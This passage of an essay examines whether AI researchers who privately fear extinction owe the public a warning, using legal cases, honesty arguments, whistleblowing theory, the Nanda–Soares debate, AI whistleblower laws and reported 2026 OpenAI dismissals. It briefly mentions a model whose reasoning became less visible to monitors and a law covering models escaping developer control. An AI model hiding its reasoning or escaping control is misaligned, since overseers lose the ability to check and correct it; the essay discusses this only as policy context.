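The other limit is that the victim must be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a county that had released a teenager, James, into his mother's custody although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. Within 24 hours he killed a boy named Jonathan Thompson. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, James's mother or other parents, because Jonathan belonged to "a large amorphous public group of potential targets". California was supervising about 315,000 people on probation, and the judges feared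 that the public would stop listening if there were too many warnings. Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He pointed out that a doctor must warn a patient whose medicine makes driving dangerous, and that it would be absurd if this duty protected only motorists the doctor could identify in advance.

Everyone is a potential victim of extinction, so nobody needs to identify the victims, and a single public statement can reach more of them than any number of letters to parents. The judges' doubt about whether general warnings help is more serious. A parent who knew about James could have kept a child indoors, but nobody can shelter from a superintelligence. People can at most press governments and companies to act, which works only if many people do it.

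This suggests that warning officials may sometimes do more good than warning the public. *Tarasoff* allows for that, because a therapist can meet the duty by warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, notifying the police or taking other reasonable steps. But an attempt that plainly fails may not be enough. Moore had gone to the police, and the court still allowed the claim because the therapists knew that Poddar was free and dangerous. A researcher who tells a manager their fears and then sees the lab carry on as before is in much the same position. Moore also argued that he had to obey his superior, but the court left that question open.

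Premise 3 is the one most likely to fail, because for some researchers speaking out would be expensive.

### The claim of the people at risk

A patient with an incurable disease is entitled to hear the diagnosis, even if it won't help them live longer. People who face a risk that others have created may be similarly entitled to hear about it. If so, the researcher owes them the estimate whether or not it makes them safer.

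1. People have a claim to some say in whether others expose them to a grave risk.
2. They can't consent to a risk, or object to it, if those who create it hide what they know about it.
3. A researcher who helps to build advanced AI, and privately fears that it will cause extinction, hides something that people need to know.
4. So the researcher wrongs them by keeping quiet.

Premise 1 can be true even if nobody needs everyone's consent before imposing a risk. The argument requires only that people should have a fair chance to object.

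Premise 3 is easier to dispute, because the danger is publicly known. Hinton has warned about it since 2023, and in the same year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But people outside the labs can't easily find out how many of the builders believe the danger is real. That matters because most people judge an unfamiliar technology partly by the confidence of its makers. Someone who assumes that the warnings come from a few eccentrics has less reason to object than someone who knows that much of the staff agrees with them.

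A critic could reply that people are entitled to the facts about a risk but not to researchers' private opinions. Airline passengers should know if an engine is faulty, but they have no right to know that one of the mechanics is a nervous flyer. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can inspect an engine, but nobody can measure the risk from superintelligence, so expert judgement is a large part of the evidence. Still, experts' estimates vary so widely that they are weak evidence, and researchers therefore owe people their reasons more than their numbers. Hubinger told the public more by saying that his company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence than by giving his estimate of "more than 10%".

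The argument also applies to optimists. If the public has a claim to know what the builders of AI think, it should hear from those who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% as well as those who put it at 30%. An optimistic researcher who stays silent while alarmed colleagues speak also helps to mislead the public about what researchers think.

*The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) argues that leaking state secrets is a kind of political vigilantism, because the leaker crosses boundaries the state has set, but that it can be justified if the leaker acts with suitable restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. This argument is about what people may do, so it doesn't show that anyone must speak. But a researcher who states their own view of the danger leaks nothing and needs much less justification than someone who publishes classified files.

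The company has the main responsibility to inform people, since it decides to build. If it published a frank account of what its researchers believed, a further statement from one of them would add little. If it doesn't publish one, the duty falls on individual researchers.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

1. It is wrong to deceive people about a matter of life and death.
2. A researcher who fears extinction and hides the fear deceives people.
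3. So it is wrong to hide it.

Whether premise 2 is true depends on how the researcher hides the fear. The researcher could lie, which means asserting something they believe is false and intending the hearer to believe it. They could also mislead people with true statements chosen to leave them with a false belief. Chappell, in *The ‘Snakish Cunning of the Saints’*, discusses a story about St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him as he was rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed on. Or the researcher could keep silent, and so assert nothing.

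Suppose a journalist asks a researcher whether AI could kill everyone, and the researcher puts the risk at 20%. Answering "no" would be a lie. Answering "today's models couldn't possibly do that" would be true, but misleading if the question was plainly about future systems. Declining the interview would be staying silent.

Misleading people can be as bad as lying to them, especially when they rely on the speaker's expertise. Athanasius had a good excuse because the men in the other boat meant him harm, but a researcher who misleads newspaper readers doesn't have that excuse. The California Supreme Court came close to this view in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). School officials had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct, and he allegedly molested a pupil at his next school. The officials had no general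 duty to reveal the complaints, but the court held that once they chose to praise him, they could be liable for half-truths that foreseeably put others in physical danger.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They describe people who privately want all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly support milder measures, because they think a halt is politically impossible and fear that nobody will take them seriously if they call for one. Since these people hope to gain influence by hiding their view, Leahy and Alfour call it lying for personal gain.

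Leahy and Alfour's main example is responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to add safeguards, or to pause, if its models reach specified levels of danger. They say that many supporters of these policies privately wanted a halt but were much quieter about it. As a result, people told the two men that their call for a halt was a minority view even among those who worried about AI. habryka and OliviaJ discussed the essay soon afterwards in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, and OliviaJ agreed that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest.

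Many readers objected to the word "lying". One was Eric Neyman, who worked at the Alignment Research Center with Christiano, one of the essay's targets. He replied that most people wouldn't call hiding a belief lying, and that accusing others of bad faith makes honest discussion almost impossible. Alfour responded in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, which defines lying as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepts that, by this definition, people can lie by accident and some lies are justified. But then calling something a lie no longer implies the blame that it did in the original essay. "Misleading" would have been more accurate and almost as serious a charge.

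Another objection is that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. When Leahy and Gabe posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader compared this to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Such a campaigner misleads people only if they pretend that $15 is the ideal.

The accused may also not hold the belief they are said to be hiding, and critics who assume that they do can mistake disagreement for dishonesty. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, pointed out that many of those the essay criticised thought other policies could bring the risk below 10% without a halt. He thought that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could reduce it to below 5%. Christiano denied hiding anything and said he often told people that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly.

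One commenter thought researchers should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic, but saw no reason why they should all call for a pause. The commenter argued that climate scientists helped their cause by saying that warming was real, but that pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth did harm. This seems right, because a duty to disclose an extinction estimate doesn't include a duty to support any particular policy.

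These replies defend most of the people who kept quiet or compromised, but not anyone who gave a reassuring answer to a direct question. Eli Tyre, another commenter, had spoken to people in AI policy and thought many of them said only things they believed but left out whatever sounded too strange. For instance, they would warn about AI-designed bioweapons but not mention AI taking over. Tyre didn't call that lying, but he would call it a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and their answer implied a lower risk than they privately believed.

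Real answers are harder to classify. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then asked about jobs, and Altman kept to that subject in his answer. Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. When they asked again, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A reader on the forum called this a lie of omission. The phrase was a mild one for extinction, though the senators had just heard Altman's stronger words read aloud.

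Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, gave an even more ambiguous answer at another hearing. When a senator asked how worried to be about apocalyptic risks, and how soon, Matheny said he didn't know. Some commenters thought he was hiding his real view, while others thought he was truthfully answering the part about timing.

Everyone who speaks leaves something out, and *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* notes that even people who say only true things tend to choose the ones that make them look good. So honesty can't require researchers to say everything they think. A more reasonable test is whether listeners would come away with a false belief about the danger itself. A safety researcher who says only true things in cheerful interviews about technical progress, but never mentions fearing that it will come too late, could fail that test.

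### What scientists owe as scientists

1. Everyone has a responsibility not to be reckless or negligent.
2. Being a scientist doesn't remove that responsibility.
3. A researcher who foresees that their work may help to cause extinction, and does nothing about it, is reckless.
4. Telling the people at risk is part of what the researcher must do about it.
5. So the researcher has a duty to tell them.

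The first three premises come from the philosopher Heather Douglas's *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), which attacks the idea that scientists should pursue knowledge and leave the consequences to others. The physicist Percy Bridgman had defended that idea in 1947. On Douglas's definitions, negligent people create an unreasonable risk that they should have noticed but didn't, while reckless people know about the risk and create it anyway. For example, someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if it doesn't occur to them that the fire might spread, and reckless if it does and they still light the match. A researcher who has estimated the risk of extinction already knows about that risk, as the reckless person does.

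Some jobs do release people from ordinary responsibilities. A defence lawyer needn't report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the job of foreseeing the harm that research may do, and often only the researchers could foresee it. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, Hans Bethe worked out whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone, and he found that it could not. Outsiders could hardly have known to ask the question. Douglas also denies that knowledge matters more than everything else, since nobody would let scientists test chemicals on children, however much they might learn.

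Premise 4 adds to Douglas's argument, and Bethe's example shows why it needs a defence. He took the danger seriously and investigated it, but he didn't tell the public, because the project was secret. An AI researcher might also act on the danger without telling the public, by doing safety research or quietly resigning. Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?* quotes Douglas's view in its bluntest form, that recognising harmful effects and doing nothing is reckless. But disclosure is only one of the things a researcher can do.

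A better defence of premise 4 starts from what Douglas says about scientists' independence. Somebody has to weigh the dangers of research, and if scientists won't, they must let others oversee their work at every stage. Those overseers will need to know what the scientists know. A researcher who relies on governments to step in, as Coxon once did, therefore has to make sure that they hear about the danger, because otherwise they won't know they have a decision to make.

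Bethe weighed the danger of catastrophe privately, but he could finish his calculation and rule it out. Nobody can do that for superintelligence, so a researcher who keeps working and says nothing is deciding alone, on everyone's behalf, that an unresolved risk is worth taking. Douglas's argument therefore gives such a researcher a strong reason to speak, and a weaker one to someone who has left the field, because that person is no longer creating the risk.

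### Whistleblowing without a secret

Philosophers usually discuss when employees should speak out against their employers under the heading of whistleblowing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that people often treat whistleblowing as needing justification. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* gives two reasons it might: it can break a promise to the employer, and it can be disloyal to colleagues, who may lose their jobs.

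Richard De George's theory justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) summarises five conditions:

1. The company's actions will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has reported the concern to a supervisor.
3. If the supervisor did nothing, the employee has taken it further, to the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
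5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change and is worth the personal risk.

Ethics Sage treats all five as conditions for permission. In De George's own version, the first three make whistleblowing permissible, and the last two make it obligatory. Extinction is serious enough for condition 1, at least if a substantial chance of harm counts. Conditions 2 and 3 are easy to meet in a lab whose leaders already share the fear, though an employee can still ask them to act on it. The last two are harder to meet. Informed estimates differ so widely that nobody has documents that would convince every impartial observer that AI is likely to kill everyone, and few individuals can expect their own statement to change much. So on De George's theory, most researchers may speak but don't have to.

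Researchers may owe more than that conclusion implies. De George's conditions are strict because a whistleblower typically exposes an employer's secrets and accuses particular people of wrongdoing. A researcher can say "I think this could kill us all" without doing either. It is odd to demand documentary evidence from someone who only gives an honest opinion and the reasons for it.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis argued that theories like De George's don't fit the facts. They present whistleblowing as a way to prevent harm without excessive personal sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often suffer badly and prevent nothing. Roger Boisjoly, for example, an engineer on the space shuttle programme, testified after the shuttle *Challenger* had exploded. Davis proposes instead that whistleblowers are trying to avoid complicity in a wrong. On this theory, employees must reveal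 what they know from their work if they justifiably and correctly believe that their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.

The last part of Davis's theory fits capabilities researchers poorly, because someone who posts a warning and then returns to pretraining contributes as much to the model as before. The theory fits some safety researchers better. If a company cites its respected safety team as proof that everything is under control, a member who privately disagrees lends the company a reputation it doesn't deserve, and can stop doing so by disagreeing publicly.

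Both theories assume there is some wrongdoing to report, and a lab that trains powerful models does so openly, so Coxon had a point when he refused to call himself a whistleblower. But what people inside a lab believe can affect whether its conduct is wrong. On Douglas's definitions, a company that builds a dangerous system because it failed to notice the danger is negligent, while one whose leaders expect a serious chance of extinction and build it anyway may be reckless. An employee who reveals that the leaders are afraid therefore tells us much more about how to judge the lab's conduct than one who reveals only their own fear.

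### Three researchers who say nothing of their fears

Carla, Dev and Elin do capabilities research at a frontier lab, and each privately puts the chance of extinction at 20%. Carla often tells reporters that her company takes safety very seriously and that its present models don't threaten humanity, both of which are true. Dev has never said anything about AI in public. Elin hasn't either, but dozens of her colleagues have publicly said exactly what she thinks.

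| Argument | Carla, who reassures the press | Dev, who never speaks | Elin, whose view others voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn | Applies | Applies if speaking is cheap and tells people something new | Hardly applies |
| Claim of the people at risk | Applies | Applies | Applies weakly |
| Honesty | Applies strongly | Doesn't usually apply | Doesn't usually apply |
| Responsibility as a scientist | Applies | Applies while he continues the work | Applies, but others have already done most of the telling |

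Carla is in the worst position, because she is the only one who misleads anybody. The honesty argument applies to her whether or not a warning would help. If she had never given an interview, she could have stayed silent without being dishonest, but she chose to reassure people, and thousands of readers now have a false idea of what she thinks. Turning down the next interview won't correct that, so she has a reason to speak that Dev doesn't have.

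Dev's silence doesn't mislead the public, because hardly anyone has heard of him and so nobody draws conclusions from what he doesn't say. The combined silence of thousands of lab employees, though, could lead people to think that all is well. The case against Dev is that he keeps information from people he helps to put at risk, and it is stronger the more he knows that they can't find out elsewhere.

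If twenty people on a beach are already shouting about the current, nobody needs a twenty-first. Elin can likewise say that others have already given her warning, although hers would add something that another shout would not. People have heard what Hubinger and Marks think but don't know whether they are typical, and each researcher who says the same is slight evidence that they are. An anonymous survey of the whole staff would be much better evidence. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that scientists can reconcile their responsibilities as a group even when individuals can't meet all of them. Douglas (2018), in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, holds that the minimum standards for the scientific community are more demanding than those for each scientist. On this view, the researchers at Elin's lab together owe the public an honest picture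 of what they believe, and her share might be to push for a survey and answer it truthfully.

She does have to check that her colleagues have told the people who need to know, because hundreds of researchers may each be assuming that the others have. If a reporter or a senator asks for her own opinion, it no longer matters how many others have given theirs. She can say what she thinks or openly decline to answer, but she can't do what Carla does.

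## What a researcher would have to say, what it costs and what it achieves

If Carla, Dev or Elin said only "I'm worried about AI", it would tell people very little, because people also hear this about job losses and fake videos. A researcher who fears extinction can say that the danger is real, how likely they think it is, why they think so, and what they want governments or companies to do. They can say any of these without the others.

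### What there is to disclose

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed a one-sentence statement, released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were saying that the danger was real, but the sentence contains no probability, argument or proposal, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

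Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, quoted the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A probability shows how worried a researcher is, but listeners can't check it unless the researcher also gives reasons, such as Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

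One example of a policy is a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for in a 2025 open letter. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supported developing superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories to the letter.

Nobody can infer which policies a person supports from their estimate of the risk of extinction, or the reverse. In an online discussion in 2025, an Anthropic employee wrote that a worldwide moratorium on AI progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The same person did capabilities research and thought that work was probably good on balance. An OpenAI employee thought superintelligence had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering people in the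 next few decades and felt good about speeding up capabilities, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Anyone who knew only that both would accept some kind of ban would have greatly overestimated the OpenAI employee's fear.

A researcher who wants to be understood therefore has to say that they think AI could cause extinction and give their main reasons. Giving a probability helps if they can explain what it covers. Policy recommendations are the hardest thing to demand of them, since training models teaches people little about treaties.

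### The demand for public support of a ban

In a 2025 essay, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau addressed people who join AI companies to make them safer, who think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or permanent loss of human power, and who would prefer a ban to the present course. They argued that these people should say publicly that a saner world would agree not to build this technology until someone knows how to do it safely.

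They didn't ask anyone to resign. An employee can stay and say "nobody should be doing this, and until governments stop everyone I'll try to make my company less dangerous". Employees with influence should also press their company to let staff speak without retaliation, and say so publicly if it refuses. Everyone else should praise people who join a lab and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

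The main argument is about coordination. In the stag hunt, a game taken from Rousseau, each hunter can catch a rabbit alone, but catching a stag takes the whole group. If each hunter wants the stag but doubts that the others do, they all go after rabbits. Bagiński and Buteau think lab staff are in this position. Many would welcome an agreement to stop, but few say so. Each of them therefore concludes that an agreement is hopeless and settles for small improvements from inside the lab.

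They also worry about how staying silent affects the researchers themselves. Someone joins a lab to push for safety, makes one sensible compromise after another, and ends up doing ordinary work while telling themselves that a worse person would take the job if they left. A public statement gives outsiders something to hold them to and helps distinguish them from people who talk about safety to make a well-paid job look noble.

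Several readers disliked the idea of enforcing this with suspicion, and one called it a threat. Bagiński and Buteau replied that they didn't want anyone to state a belief they didn't hold. But if friends and colleagues withhold respect from anyone who stays quiet, people who disagree with a ban have a reason to pretend they support it. Statements made under that pressure are poor evidence of what people believe.

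### Nanda and Soares

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied beneath the essay that he wouldn't do what it asked. He thought a ban had little political chance and that governments would probably implement one badly. He preferred policies that were more likely to happen, and he didn't think alignment was so hard that every plan short of a ban would fail. He expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people at the lab and reduce his influence there. He also asked critics to remember that he might simply disagree with them before they concluded that the company had corrupted him.

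Soares answered that many policymakers can't tell whether the race to superintelligence or its dangers are real, and look to the labs for a signal. If nobody there says that the world would be better off without the race, officials reasonably conclude that the builders aren't very worried. He accepted that hiding one's views to keep influence was "not necessarily wrong" for a given person, but if everyone in the labs does so, the world never gets the warning.

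Nanda doubted that a few more voices would matter when Hinton was already warning of the danger and the heads of the labs weren't asking anyone to shut them down. He wrote that he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees were willing to ask for a shutdown. Even if half of all safety staff did, the other half would disagree, and officials would still see experts divided.

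Soares thought that officials hear "there's a lot of risk" very differently from "please stop everyone, including me". Several elected officials had told him they noticed that nobody in the labs was saying the second. He guessed that if even twelve respected people inside one lab said this, the view could become acceptable there, which might eventually make it easier for the head of a lab to say it too.

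They disagreed less about method. Nanda suggested that anyone who wanted to change a lab's culture would do better to write an internal memo, which colleagues would read but the press wouldn't, and Soares agreed that this was probably best for researchers with no public profile. They still disagreed about interviews. Soares complained that people who listen to podcasts about alignment hear plenty of optimism and none of the horror that a risk above 5% deserves. Nanda explained that large companies let staff talk to the media only while they trust them not to produce alarming headlines, so a researcher who kept doing so would lose permission. He thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back. He admitted that viewers of one of his own interviews might draw wrong conclusions about what he believed, which he called a real drawback but one worth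 accepting.

Soares wasn't satisfied. He thought a researcher could mention in a friendly aside that the situation was crazy and stopping would be better, then return to the technical conversation. If a company withdrew permission over that, he thought the researcher should probably leave and say why, because the company would be using its safety staff to make a reckless race look responsible.

Nanda is right that nobody has to endorse a policy they expect to fail, and his disagreement with Bagiński and Buteau was about policy. His defence of guarded interviews is weaker. Listeners may well discount what a company's employee says, but they don't know how much to discount it, and a scientist explaining an experiment doesn't look like a spokesman. Nanda has since corrected any false impression by publicly putting the risk at 10% or more.

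### Whether officials respond to blunt speech

Part of that exchange was about how politicians react when somebody tells them plainly that AI might kill everyone. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) collected what evidence he had. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start to wipe people out in as little as three years.

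Soares also cited early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that most politicians and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Seven people are also a small sample from which to predict how a legislature will behave.

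His other example shows how hard it is to learn from a single political defeat. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that Soares described as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend of Soares who had helped to draft it thought that a slightly milder bill might have passed, but Soares thought it was already too mild. J. D. Vance had complained that AI regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents", which suggested to Soares that politicians saw the issue as a dispute about market power. He argued that nobody who believed that everyone might die would propose annual reports, so the modest bill made the warning look insincere. He conceded that he and his friend could each explain the veto in a way that fitted what they already thought.

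He judges courage by what people say, however politely they say it. To pass his test, a speaker must name what they think is the main problem. Someone who fears superintelligence but tells a senator only that terrorists might misuse AI fails. Someone who says "nobody should be allowed to build this, but I'm trying to because I think I'd do it better than the next person" passes, whatever one thinks of their conduct. An optimist who thinks extinction is unlikely because they expect humanity to change course also fails unless they say that the present course leads to disaster.

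One commenter on the essay warned against treating these beliefs as obvious. If a researcher talks as though everyone already agrees, a listener who has never thought about superintelligence will feel stupid or suspicious and won't raise their real objections.

### Whether speaking can do harm

The philosopher Stephen John argued in 2018 that openness can leave the public with less accurate beliefs. Many people misunderstand how science works, thinking, for example, that good scientists never make judgement calls. When they see how scientists actually behave, they trust scientists less, even if the science is sound. In 2009 somebody released thousands of hacked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and many readers took ordinary conversation between colleagues as proof of fraud. John thinks scientists should communicate so that people believe what is well supported,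 which complete openness doesn't always achieve.

An extinction estimate could easily be misunderstood in this way. People who take a scientist's "10%" for a measurement may dismiss everything else the scientist said when they learn it was an informed guess. That is a good reason to explain what the number is, or to leave it out and give reasons instead, but not to pretend to be calm. John's argument also depends on the hidden material being likely to mislead people, whereas the fact that many builders of AI fear it is true, relevant and easy to understand. And if the public later learned that researchers had kept quiet for its own good, it would have good reason to distrust them.

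Another complaint is that warnings are marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. This suspicion makes sense when the speaker loses nothing by warning and either asks for nothing or asks for rules that only rich companies could follow. It makes less sense when an employee criticises their employer, gives up money or asks governments to restrain the whole industry, including their own lab. The policy a researcher favours is therefore useful evidence of sincerity, even though researchers have no special expertise in policy.

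Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general danger in 2016, which they called the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it would be too dangerous to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. The decision fell to whoever was most optimistic about publishing, and in a large group somebody is likely to be too optimistic. Suppose that publishing would be a mistake, and that each of 20 scientists independently has a 5% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

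1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent, for example by taking a vote.

The curse applies only if one person acting alone can bring about the result, as when someone publishes a dangerous virus or a secret training method. It mostly doesn't apply to saying "I think AI could kill everyone". Hinton said that years ago, so another researcher who says it adds only one more piece of testimony. If the aim is for the public to understand what lab staff believe, many of them have to speak. The danger is then that too few will, because each waits for the others, as in the stag hunt.

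A single speaker can still do damage. One commenter on Bagiński and Buteau's essay had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and now thought it premature. The commenter argued that premature calls for a pause may sound like crying wolf and use up support needed later. Bagiński and Buteau's side replied that the one-sentence extinction statement of the same year had aged well. A demand to stop now can go out of date if nothing happens for a year, unlike a claim that the danger is real. So a researcher has more reason to consult others about when to campaign than about whether to admit to a fear.

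### When the company has already given a warning

A US company that offers shares to the public must describe the main risks in its prospectus, and Anthropic's includes warnings about the company's own technology. An employee might conclude that the firm has now told everyone, so there is nothing left to disclose.

A prospectus is a poor substitute, though. Lawyers write its list of risks for investors, partly so that shareholders can't later claim that nobody told them. Readers know this, so they treat a warning about catastrophe much like a warning that a key executive might leave. The prospectus also doesn't show how many of the staff believe the warning or how likely they think a catastrophe is.

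The public learns more from warnings by senior people. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the post as part of an argument inside OpenAI about how fast the race could safely go. An OpenAI researcher who agrees with Pachocki could fairly point to his post. A researcher who thinks the risk is much higher than the post implies, or that the company isn't acting on the warning, still has something to add.

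A company's warning therefore substitutes for an employee's own only so far as the employee agrees with it. It doesn't release someone in Carla's position from the duty to speak out, because she has already reassured reporters in her own name.

### What speaking can cost

For years OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, wouldn't sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, so he didn't lose the money, but he couldn't have known that when he refused.

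Kokotajlo also described subtler pressure, telling Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of human-level AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. In the discussion beneath Bagiński and Buteau's essay, someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to speak publicly, even when they didn't much care whether OpenAI fired them. But the Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium regularly said so inside the company and found that it did them little harm. The consequences seem to depend heavily on the lab, the manager and the person.

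In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Nanda and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. Building something that might kill everyone wasn't illegal, and Sayidali and colleagues explain that existing law mainly protects people who report crimes and other violations, so it gave the signatories little help.

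California has filled part of this gap with SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

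The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so Hubinger would probably qualify and a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably wouldn't. It covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, and doesn't mention journalists or posts on X. Older Californian law bars employers from controlling their staff's political activities. The state's Supreme Court has read "political activities" broadly, but it's uncertain whether the law would protect a post about extinction.

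A federal law might reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and in late September 2026 he tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that it was still pending, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. A general belief that superintelligence may kill everyone doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

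So the law mainly protects people who take specific facts to particular officials. Someone who publicly states a belief about the future has less protection but also needs less, because they reveal no secrets and break no confidentiality agreement.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

In the exchange with Soares, Nanda said he wasn't worried about labs firing people for speaking out, because it would be unwise to create a martyr. Another commenter thought he was giving the labs too much credit. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. All three had voiced alarm or criticism in public. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

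The dispute is about what they told outsiders. On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the report as a possible leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says the company suspected the three of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

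OpenAI's research leaders said the three fired safety researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a note printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are private.

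The researchers told a different story, and each gave a different reason for being fired. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI had told him, with nothing in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had complained that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He had shared a proposal for keeping AI reasoning visible with Greenblatt, but said he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets. Wang said she was told it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman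 said the company had no problem with the access itself.

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted in Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

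Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to decide between these accounts. It seems unlikely that the company was punishing researchers for their extinction estimates as such. The three who lost their jobs did not include Marcus Williams, whose estimate was far higher than Balesni's, or Leo Gao, who had publicly called for a slowdown. All three had pushed for closer work with outsiders on safety, which is consistent with both OpenAI's claim that they were careless with secrets and their own claim that the company wanted less scrutiny.

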